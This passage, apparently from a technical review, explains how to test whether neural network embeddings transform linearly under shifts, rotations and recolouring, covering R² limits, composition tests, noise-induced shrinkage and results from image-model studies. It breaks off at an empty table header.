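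The limit matters most for small shifts. With the same noise and a shift of 10 degrees, the identity baseline scores 0.931. The true rotation's skill is only 0.43, because noise causes most of the error that remains. Garg proposes a scale that takes account of both ends, for readouts and other probes:

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the score of a simple baseline and the ceiling is the best achievable score. With the identity as the floor and the canonical-correlation limit as the ceiling, the true rotation recovers 99% of the available range. The skill score is the special case with a ceiling of 1.

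A probe may also score lower on a harder split because the best possible score is lower. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies, then probed the networks for a quantity they needed to weight the studies correctly. On a different kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best possible R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the quantity. The probe recovered a slightly larger share of the available range on the new data, 82% compared with 78%.

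Szablewski and Masiak applied their limit to Gemma 2 2B, whose embeddings have 2,304 coordinates. They divided a map's R² in the whitened space by the limit and called the ratio transport efficiency. For neighbouring layers, efficiency rose almost steadily as they allowed the map more directions, and came close to 1 when the map could use nearly all of them. For layers seven or ten apart, it levelled off earlier and at a lower value. They also estimated the effective number of linearly predictable directions from how evenly the squared correlations were spread, and got 2,198 for neighbouring layers and 1,291 for layers ten apart.

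The limit applies to R² in the whitened space, so it is not comparable with an ordinary pooled R². Estimating it also takes a lot of data. If there are no more pairs than coordinates and the embeddings are linearly independent, the sample correlations are all 1 and so is the limit. With N pairs of unrelated d-dimensional embeddings, the average squared sample correlation is about d/N. Szablewski and Masiak's training set had 150,000 tokens, so this chance contribution is about 0.015.

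A low limit on R² can come from noise or from a non-linear rule. If half the objects circle clockwise and half anticlockwise, on circles of slightly different size, a non-linear rule can be exact, but the best linear map averages the two rotations. For a shift of 60 degrees, that map's R² can't exceed about 0.25.

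## Predicting large shifts from small ones

Almost any smooth curve looks linear over a small enough shift, so a good score on small shifts is weak evidence of a linear action. Predicting large shifts is a harder test. If the action is linear, applying the one-step matrix M(1) k times predicts the effect of a shift of k steps, and a researcher can check that prediction against the network.

### Two kinds of extrapolation

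Suppose a researcher fits a transition model on the numbers 1 to 60, using shifts of 1, 2 and 3. Testing it on larger shifts is step-size extrapolation, and testing it on larger numbers is range extrapolation.

| Test pair | Shift size used in fitting? | Both numbers in the fitted range? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 22 | yes | yes | neither kind of extrapolation |
| 10 to 50 | no | yes | step-size extrapolation |
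| 80 to 82 | yes | no | range extrapolation |
| 50 to 90 | no | no | both at once |

A model that predicts large shifts correctly can still fail on values left out of the fit, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose the embeddings of 1 to 60 are evenly spaced along a straight line that turns a sharp corner at 60. A constant offset fitted below 60 predicts the shift from 10 to 50 exactly but moves the embedding of 80 in the wrong direction. Now suppose the embeddings lie on a circle and the fitted rotation per step is half a degree too large. One-step predictions are almost perfect everywhere on the circle, including arcs left out of the fit, but the error grows with each additional step.

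*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) contains an example of range failure at a fixed step size. It trained two networks to predict the next embedding in PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. Training used only scenes oriented between 0 and 90 degrees, and testing rotated the same held-out scenes into each quadrant. The ordinary network's squared error, divided by the squared distance the embedding moved, was 1.14 in the training quadrant and 15.70 in the worst of the other three. A value above 1 is worse than predicting no change, so this network had not learned a useful rule even where it was trained. The other network had rotation equivariance built in, which guarantees equal error in all four quadrants, and its error was 0.26 in each.

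*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) presents a method for extrapolating beyond the training range. In one example, the training data cover cannon shots at speeds from 30 to 60, and the target speed is 65. The model starts from the known trajectory at 60 and applies a change of +5, which occurs between other pairs of speeds in the training data, so only the combination is new. The method assumes that a change of +5 follows the same rule outside the training range, which the training data alone cannot confirm.

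Some experiments test a longer shift and a later time at once. *Self-Supervised Learning of Universal Latent Spaces for Operator Learning* took the embeddings of a physical field at time steps 0 and 8, which lie on a sphere, and continued the arc between them at the same angular speed to steps 12 and 16. For spreading heat and merging bumps, the true path was close to this arc but did not match it exactly. The method was limited to changes that happen in place. An error at step 16 could come from the longer shift or from the later time, so finding the cause requires testing them separately.

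### The composition test

The composition test applies the one-step map k times and compares the result with the observed embedding:

M(1)ᵏ φ(x) ≈ φ(x + k).

If the map also adds a fixed vector a, then k applications give Mᵏφ(x) + (Mᵏ⁻¹ + … + M + I)a. Each application has to start from the previous prediction, because starting from the true embedding would only repeat the one-step test.

Researchers in molecular dynamics use a close relative, the Chapman–Kolmogorov test. They simulate the motion of a molecule, such as a protein, and sort its shapes into a small number of states. A Markov state model then gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state after a fixed delay, called the lag time τ. As *Machine Learning in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecular Systems* (2022) explains, the simplest estimate counts the transitions in the simulation and divides each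 row of counts by its total. If T(τ) is the resulting matrix, the test checks whether

T(kτ) ≈ T(τ)ᵏ,

where the left side comes from counting transitions at the longer lag. *Markov State Models of protein-protein encounters* (2021) describes the usual plot, which shows both sides with error bars at successive multiples of the lag time.

The equation can fail because the states leave out information. *Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (Paul, Wu and colleagues, 2018) points out that the composition rule holds for a complete description of the molecule but not necessarily after a reduction in dimension. An embedding has the same problem when it keeps a cosine but drops its sine. For the twelve months, the best one-step prediction multiplies the cosine by cos 30°, or 0.87. Applying it six times multiplies the cosine by 0.42, but the correct factor for six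 months is −1. The composed map therefore has an R² of −1.02, although a map fitted directly at six months would be perfect.

Passing the composition test doesn't show that the reduced description is complete. Paul and colleagues simulated particles hopping along a chain of eight sites, which has 256 possible arrangements, and described each arrangement by 17 numbers. A model built on these numbers correctly predicted how the particle count in one half of the chain relates to the later count in the other half at every lag they tested, but it missed two of the full system's most predictable patterns. An embedding that ignores x also passes the composition test perfectly, with the identity matrix.

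A lookup table can also pass this test. If M sends the embedding of every number from 1 to 99 exactly to the next one, then M² must send each to the one after that, so correct predictions of larger shifts add no evidence beyond the one-step fit. A better test is to hold out the numbers 41 to 60 when fitting M, then predict 61 from 40 with M²¹. A true rotation can make this prediction, but a lookup table can't because it has no entry for the step from 40 to 41.

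### Plotting the score against k

A useful plot shows held-out R² against k for three predictions: the composed map M(1)ᵏ, a map fitted directly to pairs k steps apart, and the identity baseline. If R² falls for the composed map but stays high for the direct map, a linear map can predict the k-step shift, but repeating the one-step map doesn't produce it. If both fall, either no linear map predicts the large shift well or there are too few pairs to fit one.

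All three lines need the same test pairs at each k. The numbers from 1 to 100 contain 99 pairs one step apart but only 20 pairs 80 steps apart, and those 20 all start at 20 or below. If the score changes with k, the different starting values may therefore be the cause. One way to avoid this is to use the same starting values for every k. Resampling whole contexts, such as sentences or objects, gives error bars that account for the similarity of pairs within a context.

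### How one-step errors add up

The error of the composed map is an exact sum of one-step errors. Let rⱼ = Mφ(x + j) − φ(x + j + 1) be the error of the one-step prediction made from the true embedding at x + j. Then

Mᵏφ(x) − φ(x + k) = Mᵏ⁻¹r₀ + Mᵏ⁻²r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁.

Substituting the definition of each rⱼ on the right makes all the intermediate terms cancel. The map carries each error forward through all the remaining steps. If M preserves lengths, the total error can grow in proportion to k when the individual errors keep pointing the same way relative to the embedding, but it grows only as √k when they are random and independent.

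A map that stretches vectors magnifies errors from earlier steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the corresponding rule for non-linear models: if one step can magnify a difference by a factor L greater than 1, the error after k steps can grow roughly as Lᵏ/(L − 1). For one-step errors of size ε, the worst-case error after 50 steps is 18ε if L = 0.95, 50ε if L = 1, and 209ε if L = 1.05.

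### A rotation half a degree too large

If each step turns the embedding by 3 degrees and the fitted map turns it by 3.5, the prediction after k steps is 0.5k degrees ahead of the true point. Its R² is then 2 cos(0.5k°) − 1, which is the formula for the identity baseline on a circle with the error angle in place of the shift.

| Steps k | Composed map | Direct map at k | Identity baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
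| 1 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 1 | −1 |
| 60 | 0.73 | 1 | −3 |
| 120 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The one-step map has an R² of 0.9999, but after 120 steps the composed map is no better than predicting the mean. Because 120 steps make a full turn, predicting no change is perfect at that point. A plot that ended at 60 steps would not show either result, and a score at 120 steps alone would make the identity map look correct.

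An error of half a degree is easy to make. If the circle has radius 1 and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 0.1, about 260 pairs that share no embeddings give a standard error of 0.5 degrees. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs.

### Noise that shrinks every step

Noise in the starting embeddings shrinks a least-squares map, as it did for the months. If the noise is independent, it increases the variance in the slope's denominator but doesn't change the covariance with the target on average. Statisticians call this errors-in-variables bias. Noise in the target makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it.

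If the noise variance is 1% of the signal variance, the fitted map multiplies lengths by 1/1.01. Each step loses about 1% of the amplitude, so only 61% remains after 50 steps. On the circle, the one-step R² can't reveal this shrinkage. Measured on equally noisy embeddings, the true rotation has an R² of 0.9802 and the shrunken one 0.9803, because slight shrinkage improves predictions from a noisy start. After 50 steps, the true rotation still has an R² of 0.98, while the composed map has an R² of 0.83.

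Components with little variance shrink faster. If a component's signal variance is only four times the noise variance, the map multiplies the component by 0.8 at each step, leaving 11% of it after ten steps. Composed predictions therefore lose the small, fast waves of an embedding first and can look smoother than the real curve.

*Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise* (Dawson, Hemati and colleagues, 2015) analyses this bias in dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a matrix that maps each snapshot of a system, such as a fluid flow, to the next. The paper shows that noise makes the system look more stable than it is, as if its oscillations were dying away. It proposes three corrections, written here with the sources as the columns of X and the targets as the columns of Y.

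The direct correction subtracts the expected noise from the source's sum of squares. With m pairs and noise variance σ² in each coordinate, it gives

M = YXᵀ(XXᵀ − mσ²I)⁻¹.

This is ridge regression with a negative penalty to offset the source noise, which acts like a positive one. It requires a good estimate of σ².

The forward–backward correction needs no such estimate. It fits one map F from source to target and another map B from target to source. Noise shrinks both, so the inverse of B is too large by about the same factor that F is too small. These factors cancel in the product FB⁻¹, which estimates two steps. The matrix square root of FB⁻¹ estimates one step. A matrix can have several square roots, and Dawson and colleagues suggest taking the one closest to F.

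Total least squares allows for errors in both X and Y. It stacks X on top of Y and finds the closest matrix of rank r, where r is the number of coordinates. Each column of this matrix is a corrected source above a corrected target, and one linear map sends every corrected source exactly to its corrected target.

Dawson and colleagues tested the corrections on a noisy oscillation that neither grew nor decayed. Ordinary least squares fitted a decaying oscillation, and more data didn't help, because the error levelled off at the size of the bias. All three corrections removed almost all of the bias, and their errors kept falling as 1/√m. In a version with more coordinates and only 50 snapshots, the bias was smaller relative to the random error, so the corrections mattered less. They should be most useful for an embedding reduced to a few components and fitted to many pairs.

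*Comprehensive Robust Dynamic Mode Decomposition from Mode Extraction to Dimensional Reduction* (2026) instead removes noise and outliers before fitting the matrix, partly by penalising differences between neighbouring points in space and time. This is risky for a test of linearity, because smoothing an embedding along x could create some of the regularity that the test is meant to detect.

A neural network normally gives the same embedding for the same input, so there is no measurement error. Noise here is variation that differs between the two members of a pair, such as the effect of a sentence that suits April better than March. A sentence vector that is the same before and after the shift is not noise, because the correct map copies it, so subtracting its variance would overcorrect the map.

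### A curve with no fixed step

If an embedding contains log₁₀ x, adding 1 to x moves the embedding by 0.041 at x = 10 but by only 0.0043 at x = 100. An offset fitted near x = 10 is therefore almost ten times too large at x = 100. Applying that offset 90 times to get from x = 10 to x = 100 moves the embedding by 3.73, but the true distance is 1.

R² can be high even with this error. The offset fitted at 10 has a one-step R² of 0.80 when applied to each number from 100 to 199, because each step is small compared with the spread of the whole range. The identity baseline, which predicts no change, has an R² of 0.999 on the same pairs, so the offset does much worse.

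A free affine map fails in a different way. The map that is exact for the steps from 10 to 11 and from 20 to 21 is

log₁₀(x + 1) ≈ 0.933 log₁₀ x + 0.109.

Between those points it is nearly exact. But each application moves the embedding only part of the way towards a fixed point at 1.617, the logarithm of about 41, so the composed map never gets past that value, although the true logarithm grows without limit.

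### Telling the failures apart

| Cause | Error after k steps | Eigenvalues of M(1) | Map fitted directly at k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong angle | along the circle, equally large from every start | size 1, wrong angle | turns by a different angle from M(1)ᵏ |
| Source noise | towards the centre, equally large from every start | size below 1, right angle | shrinks once instead of k times |
| Logarithmic curve | depends on the starting value | change with the range used in fitting | still has errors that depend on the starting value |

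The eigenvalues of the direct maps make the comparison more precise. If the composition rule holds, an eigenvalue λ of M(1) becomes λᵏ in M(k). For the rotation, a direct fit at 60 steps gives half a turn, or 3 degrees per step, while the one-step map gives 3.5 degrees. A rotation of 9 degrees per step would also end at half a turn, but the one-step estimate is accurate enough to rule that out.

The decay time −k/ln|λₖ| is a convenient measure of shrinkage, where λₖ is an eigenvalue of the map fitted at k. A real decay would give the same time at every k. Researchers who build Markov state models check for this in a similar way, by looking for a lag time beyond which such timescales stop changing. With 1% source noise, every direct map shrinks by the same 1%, so the apparent decay time rises from about 100 steps at k = 1 to about 5,000 at k = 50.

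The logarithm's factor of 0.933 could be mistaken for an effect of noise, but fitting the map backwards as well distinguishes the two. For the logarithm, the backward factor is about 1.07, so the product of the two factors is close to 1. Noise shrinks both maps, so the product is below 1, and it is 0.98 in the example with 1% noise. Refitting between 100 and 200 is another check. It brings the logarithm's factor close to 1 but leaves the noise factor the same if the signal and noise variances haven't changed.

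### When the one-step map is already right

The score can fall even when the map is correct. In *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) study sequences of embeddings in which each step adds new randomness, as in a video. A model trained on squared error learns the average next embedding. They ask when applying the model k times gives the correct average embedding k steps ahead.

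If the one-step map is affine and the current embedding contains everything relevant to the next one, applying the map k times always gives the average embedding k steps ahead. Suppose the average next embedding is Bz + c, where z is the current embedding. The average two steps ahead is then the average of Bz′ + c over all possible next embeddings z′. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector can be done after averaging with the same result, so this average is B(Bz + c) + c, which is the map applied twice. Repeating the argument proves the claim for every k.

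The counterexample for curved maps is z′ = z² + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. The correct one-step map for the average is z². Starting from 0, it predicts 0 after both one and two steps. But after one step the true value is the noise, whose square averages 1, so the correct two-step average is 1. A non-linear transition model can therefore predict the one-step average exactly and still get the two-step average wrong, even without estimation error.

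Even with the right affine map, the squared error grows as new randomness accumulates. Wang and colleagues simulated a number that is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and then receives noise of variance 1. Their fitted factor was 0.9001. The squared error was 0.998 after one step and 5.10 after sixteen, close to the process's long-run variance of 5.26. Training on eight-step predictions didn't reduce the error. In a plot against k, the composed and direct maps would worsen together, which distinguishes this case from a wrong angle or shrinkage.

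In a second experiment, a point rotated by 0.4 radians (23 degrees) per step, and the network received only a noisy measurement of one of the point's two coordinates.

| Steps ahead | Squared error from one observation | Squared error from eight observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.165 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 2.268 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 0.778 | 0.056 |

The error from one observation falls at sixteen steps because by then the point has made just over a full turn and is close to where it started. With eight observations, the network can infer the hidden coordinate. Training that network on eight-step predictions instead of single steps gave almost the same error at sixteen steps, 0.053. For a reduced embedding, the corresponding fix is to restore the missing half of a cosine–sine pair.

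### Networks trained to extrapolate

These tests apply to a network that is already trained, but some methods train the network so that powers of one matrix predict its embeddings. *Unsupervised Learning of Equivariant Structure from Sequences* (2022) fits a matrix by least squares to the first few frames of a sequence, predicts later frames with powers of that matrix, and trains the network to reduce the prediction error. Because the network is trained to make these predictions accurate, their accuracy is not evidence that networks trained without this objective have the same structure.

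Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, tested whether such a matrix works outside its training range. They used handwritten digits on random checkerboard backgrounds, leaving out the 9s because a rotated 9 looks like a 6. Training covered rotations from -72 to 72 degrees in 36-degree steps, and shifts from -4 to 4 pixels in 2-pixel steps. Pixels shifted off one edge re-entered at the opposite edge.

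A single linear layer turned each image into 70 coordinates. For an image transformed by k steps, the model applied the inverse of the one-step matrix k times, which should recover the embedding of the untransformed digit. Training brought together the resulting embeddings of two versions of the same digit and taught a small classifier to recognise the digit from them. One variant used a fixed matrix that permuted the coordinates in cycles, and another learned the matrix.

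For rotated digits, a network without the matrix recognised 74–79% at the training angles but only 25–32% beyond them. When the researchers supplied the true angle, both variants recognised 95–97% at every angle, up to a half turn. When the model had to infer the angle by comparing embeddings with stored examples, accuracy was 85–90%.

Horizontal shifts gave less uniform results. These are the accuracies when the model knew the shift:

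| Shift to one side, in pixels | No matrix | Fixed matrix | Learned matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (in training) | 89.5% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| 4 (in training) | 88.2% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 59.4% | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| 12 | 29.6% | 93.8% | 83.6% |
| 14 | 28.3% | 92.3% | 83.7% |

The learned matrix extrapolated well but lost about 12 percentage points at the largest shifts, while the fixed matrix lost about 4. Errors accumulating over repeated applications of the learned matrix would produce this pattern, although the layer that creates the embedding may also work less well on unfamiliar positions. The experiment tests both kinds of extrapolation together, because an image shifted by 14 pixels is in a new position and requires seven applications of the matrix.

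Three features made the task easier than a test of an existing network. A shift that wraps around only reorders the pixels, so it already acts linearly on the image. Training also pushed the 70th power of the learned matrix towards the identity, and 70 is a multiple of both true periods (10 steps for rotations and 14 for shifts). Finally, a classifier can give the right digit even when the predicted embedding is somewhat wrong, so an accuracy of 95% doesn't imply a high R². Dinh and Deny write that there is no theory yet of how confidently to expect such matrices to work beyond the training range, and that nobody has shown that the approach scales to large, complex datasets.

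### What finitely many shifts leave open

A composition test with one-step pairs covers only whole numbers of steps, so when the variable is an angle, passing the test does not show that the rule holds for every rotation. Li and Cheng (2026) warn against this inference in *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*. Their "generators" are selected transformations, such as a quarter turn, rather than the matrix A. They build networks that process an image alongside transformed copies of it, then measure how closely the finished network follows a known rule.

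Li and Cheng's measure, Direct Equivariance Error, compares the embedding of a transformed input with the original embedding after a prescribed transformation. For a quarter turn of an image, this transformation moves each patch's vector to the patch's new position. Because the transformation isn't fitted, it can't adapt to the network's errors. On ImageNet photographs, their design reduced the error for quarter turns from 0.983 to 0.831 and raised accuracy on rotations outside the training data by 1.34 percentage points. The remaining error is large, and they describe the result as soft equivariance.

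A low error for a finite set of transformations doesn't prove that an embedding has a continuous symmetry. Suppose an embedding has the coordinates cos x, sin x and |sin 2x|. A quarter turn rotates the first two and leaves the third unchanged, so one matrix predicts every quarter turn exactly, and its powers pass the composition test for any number of steps. But an eighth of a turn changes |sin 2x| into |cos 2x|, which is not a weighted sum of the three coordinates.

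Testing more angles helps only with an assumption about how the error behaves between them. If the error is at most 0.02 at angles 10 degrees apart and can change by at most 0.004 per degree, it can't exceed 0.04 anywhere. The limit on the rate of change has to come from knowledge of the network or the images, since it can't be determined from the tested angles alone. Li and Cheng add that an embedding that has lost most of its information can also have a low error, so they report the error together with accuracy.

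### Which remedies work

Fitting several step sizes jointly is the best remedy for a wrong angle. If pairs ten steps apart determine their total rotation to within half a degree, they determine a single step to within 0.05 degrees, and R² after 120 steps rises from 0 to 0.99. Short steps are still necessary, because a rotation and the same rotation plus a full turn fit the long steps equally well. The researcher can fit the short steps first and use the result as the starting point for a fit that includes longer ones. Joint fitting also reduces the shrinkage caused by noise, as it did for the months. But step sizes used in the fit can't also be used to test extrapolation, so the researcher has to hold out still larger shifts.

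Using more step sizes doesn't always improve the fit. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of predicting a linear system several steps ahead: applying a one-step map repeatedly, fitting a separate map for each distance, and fitting a one-step map to minimise the error over several steps. When the data showed the system's complete state, the ordinary one-step fit had the lowest error for large samples. When part of the state was hidden or the measurements were noisy, separate maps could be much less biased. Reduced and noisy embeddings resemble the second case, so there is reason to include separate maps in the plot. However, a separate map can only predict a distance for which the researcher has pairs.

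Requiring the map to be orthogonal removes the shrinkage and stops the map from magnifying old errors. *Structure-Preserving Dynamic Mode Decomposition for Highly Oscillatory Dynamics of Semiclassical Schrödinger Equations* (2026) notes that the orthogonal Procrustes solution is also the total least squares solution among orthogonal maps, which explains its robustness to noise. In the examples plotted in *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms*, constraints suited to the physics gave more accurate eigenvalues than the unconstrained fit. But an orthogonal map can still rotate by the wrong angle, and it is the wrong model for a spiral or parabola. Comparing it with a noise-corrected unconstrained map shows whether the constraint is reasonable. If the unconstrained map's eigenvalues have magnitudes clearly different from 1, the shift changes lengths.

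Neither remedy helps with the logarithm, because no matrix adds 1 to x at every point of that curve. Measuring changes in x as ratios instead of differences does help. Multiplying x by 1.1 moves log₁₀ x by 0.041 whether x is 10 or 100, so the offset that overshot tenfold is now correct everywhere, and about 24 such steps lead from 10 to 100. However, the new model predicts the effect of multiplying x rather than adding to it.

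## Tests on image models

Images suit these tests because a program can rotate, shift or recolour a picture by an exact amount and produce as many pairs as needed. A flip or a quarter turn of a square image only rearranges its pixels. Rotating by other angles requires interpolation, which blurs the picture slightly.

### One map for every photograph

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the practice of fitting one map and testing it on new images. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, they pointed out that a test of whether any map exists is too easy to pass. If no two images share an embedding, a map always exists, because a researcher can in principle recover the image from its embedding, transform it and embed the result. They therefore looked for a simple map, preferably affine, that is the same for all images.

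The tests began with a hand-designed representation, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG divides an image into cells and counts the edges in each cell by direction. A left-right flip swaps the cells on the two sides, and within each cell it swaps edges that lean left with edges that lean right. This only reorders the coordinates of the representation, so a matrix reproduces the flip's effect exactly.

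For rotations and changes of size, Lenc and Vedaldi fitted affine maps on 1,000 photographs and tested them on another 1,000. Each map predicted a 5 × 5 block of cells from the surrounding 9 × 9 block, because rotation brought in content from outside the smaller block. They compared the identity baseline, least squares, ridge regression and forward selection, a sparse method that kept only k inputs for each output coordinate.

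Least squares overfitted badly because the matrix had about a million entries, and each output coordinate had roughly 2,500 possible inputs but only 1,000 training images. Ridge regression did much better. Forward selection with k = 5 did best, with only 0.2% of its coefficients nonzero. For a half turn, which reorders HOG's coordinates, forward selection had zero test error, while least squares and ridge regression did not recover the reordering.

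Sparsity helps because each output cell depends mainly on the few input cells whose content the rotation moves there. For a rotation of 45 degrees, Lenc and Vedaldi restricted every method to a small neighbourhood of those cells, and least squares, ridge regression and forward selection then performed almost equally well. Least squares had therefore failed because it had too many irrelevant inputs, not because no linear map existed. With few images, a poor score for an unrestricted map is weak evidence against a linear action.

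They also tested whether the predicted features were good enough for classification. They trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs, rotated or rescaled the test images, and used the fitted maps to compensate. At every angle and scale, the classifier then worked about as well as it did on the original images. Without the maps, it failed quickly, particularly under rotation.

### Flipping photographs inside AlexNet

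AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Each convolutional layer outputs a grid with a list of numbers at each position, and each place in the list is called a channel. Lenc and Vedaldi gave AlexNet transformed photographs, applied a fitted map to the output of one of its five convolutional layers to undo the transformation, and passed the result through the remaining layers. They measured the top-1 error, which is the share of photographs for which the network's top-ranked label was wrong. This error was 0.43 on untransformed photographs.

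| Layer where the map acts | Left–right flip | Top–bottom flip | Rescaling | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

A top-bottom flip raised the error from 0.43 to 0.75. A map at the first layer removed all of this increase, while a map at the fifth layer reduced the error to 0.51. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that deeper layers hold more specialised information, which may make a perfect map impossible for a transformation absent from the training data. Left-right flips hardly affected the network even without a map. The paper says the same of rescaling, but the errors in its table do not support this, since the error was 0.61 without a map and between 0.45 and 0.50 with one.

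The number of invariant channels suggests an explanation. The fitted map first moves each channel's values to their new positions on the grid and then mixes the channels. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced the mixing with copying for as many channels as they could without making classification more than 5% worse. At the fifth layer, copying was enough for 98% of channels under rescaling and more than 99% under left–right flips, but for only 18% under top–bottom flips and 22% under quarter turns. Under rescaling, nearly all channels still represented the same features, but at different positions.

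### When better features give worse labels

Lenc and Vedaldi fitted AlexNet's maps in two ways. Forward selection minimised the error in the predicted features, while a task-based method minimised the network's classification error. In the first two layers, forward selection gave about the same classification error as the task-based method and needed fewer training images. From the third layer on, forward selection still predicted the features more accurately, but the task-based method gave much lower classification error.

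This can happen because squared error weights each direction by its variance, while later layers may depend on directions that vary little. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate with variance 99 and another with variance 1, and the classifier uses only the second. A map that predicts the first coordinate perfectly and always guesses the mean of the second has an R² of 0.99, but its predictions give the classifier no useful information. The classifier gets every label right with a map that predicts the second coordinate perfectly and misses a tenth of the first's variance, even though that map has an R² of only 0.90.

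A low classification error doesn't prove that the action is linear either. The task-based map only has to produce features that lead to the right label, and these can differ from the features of the untransformed photograph. Sun reports a more extreme mismatch for changes of colour in recent networks. A random orthogonal matrix could score higher on a geometric measure than a correctly fitted map, even though it destroyed the network's later behaviour.

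### Colour and position in newer networks

In the main experiments, Sun rotated an object's hue around the colour wheel and recorded the embeddings from trained networks. Waves with one and two cycles per turn of the wheel accounted for 84–88% of the variation due to hue. Each wave lay in almost the same plane for different shapes (cosine at least 0.96), but its size depended on the shape. Maps based on these waves predicted the embeddings of recoloured images with a relative error of 0.17–0.40%, less than a tenth of the error from predicting no change.

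Nevertheless, a single linear map for all starting hues failed in tests where a map that depended on the starting hue succeeded, which counts against a linear action. Sun attributes the failure to differences between objects and to the faster waves that the two-wave description leaves out. Much of the regularity also came from the images and the architecture. Under one protocol, the slow waves' share was higher in an untrained network (0.976) than in a trained one (0.868).

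*On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes a test for DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. The test draws an object at random positions, moves it by a fixed amount, and fits both a free affine map and an orthogonal map between the 768-coordinate whole-image embeddings before and after the move. The paper treats a negative score for the orthogonal map as strong evidence that no linear map exists. That conclusion is too strong unless the fit also allows rescaling. If a shift multiplied every centred embedding by 0.3, a matrix would predict the new embeddings exactly, but the best orthogonal map would have an R² of −4.4. The affine map's held-out score is better evidence about linearity.

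### Networks trained to have a linear action

A low score can mean that an embedding has no linear action or that the test failed to find one. Running the same test on a positive control, a network trained to have a linear action, helps to distinguish between these explanations.

*Unsupervised Learning of Equivariant Structure from Sequences*, by Miyato, Koyama and Fukumizu, introduced the method described earlier, which trains a network so that powers of one matrix predict later frames. A digit might turn by the same angle at every step of a sequence, and by a different angle in another sequence. Each frame's embedding is a table of 16 rows and 256 columns, and one 16 × 16 matrix multiplies every column. Two frames therefore supply 256 pairs of columns, enough to fit the matrix and predict the third frame's pixels.

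A good prediction within a sequence doesn't show that the matrix works for other objects. Miyato and colleagues therefore fitted the matrix to one sequence and applied it to another with the same transformation. They compared their method with a variant in which a second network produced the matrix. These are the pixel errors for moving digits and for computer-drawn rooms (3DShapes):

| Source of the matrix | Digits, same sequence | Digits, other sequence | Rooms, same sequence | Rooms, other sequence |
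|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 6.42 | 15.91 | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Second network | 4.99 | 64.25 | 2.09 | 217.73 |

The second network gave slightly better predictions within a sequence, but its matrices contained information about the object. Swapping the matrices of two sequences also swapped the predicted digits. With least squares, the matrices for rooms were almost interchangeable.

The paper's theory doesn't fully explain this success. For a broad class of groups, it proves that the matrices for two objects are the same up to a change of coordinates, so if one is M, the other is PMP⁻¹. It doesn't prove that P is the identity, which a single map for all objects would require. The method also failed on objects rotating in three dimensions, where each frame hides part of the object. The researchers also tried learning a generator and using its matrix exponential, but they couldn't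 train that version without the embedding collapsing.

In *Equivariance by Contrast*, Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge (2025) train a network without predicting pixels. The network receives pairs of images, with the same unknown transformation relating the two images in every pair. It uses least squares to fit a matrix that maps the first embedding in each pair to the second, applies that matrix to a new image's embedding, and has to pick out the correct transformed image from about 16,000 others. Schmidt et al. prove that, with sufficiently varied data and an optimal fit, this method recovers the true hidden coordinates up to an invertible matrix L. If R is the true matrix of a transformation, the network's matrix is LRL⁻¹.

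The first test used artificial data, in which a random network had scrambled a few hidden coordinates. For rotations, rotations with reflections, and general invertible matrices in three dimensions, the recovered matrices predicted the transformed hidden coordinates with an R² of 0.997. Ordinary contrastive training, which pushes both members of a pair toward the same embedding, scored 0.

For images, the true hidden coordinates are not available, so Schmidt and colleagues used a lookup test. The network predicted an embedding, and they checked whether the correct image was among the five nearest of 20,000. On pictures of simple shapes with 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis, the correct image was in the top five 99.91% of the time, compared with 0.36% for ordinary contrastive training. This test is less strict than R², because a prediction can be some distance from its target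 and still be closer to it than to the other images.

The linear action made the object harder to identify. A classifier identified its shape and size from the embedding 74% of the time, compared with almost 100% after ordinary contrastive training, and accuracy fell towards 20% as the number of different objects grew. The method also needed about six to eight times as many pairs per matrix as the theory requires. These tests show that least squares can find a linear action when one exists, but they mainly used simple or artificial data.

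### Assuming a linear action in a sparse autoencoder

*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) uses a linear action as a working assumption. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, in the hope that each vector stands for one recognisable feature. If a network's embedding changes when an image is rotated, an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate vector for each orientation of the same shape.

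Their version gives all orientations of an image approximately the same description and learns one matrix M to account for the rotation. Starting from the identity matrix, they fit M so that Mᵖ maps the embedding of the original image to the embedding of the image after p quarter turns. Symmetries that include flips require a second matrix.

The table gives their R² for quarter turns. The last column shows the skill score defined earlier, which is the share of the identity baseline's error that the matrix removes.

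| Network | Images | R² of the learned matrix | R² of no change | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
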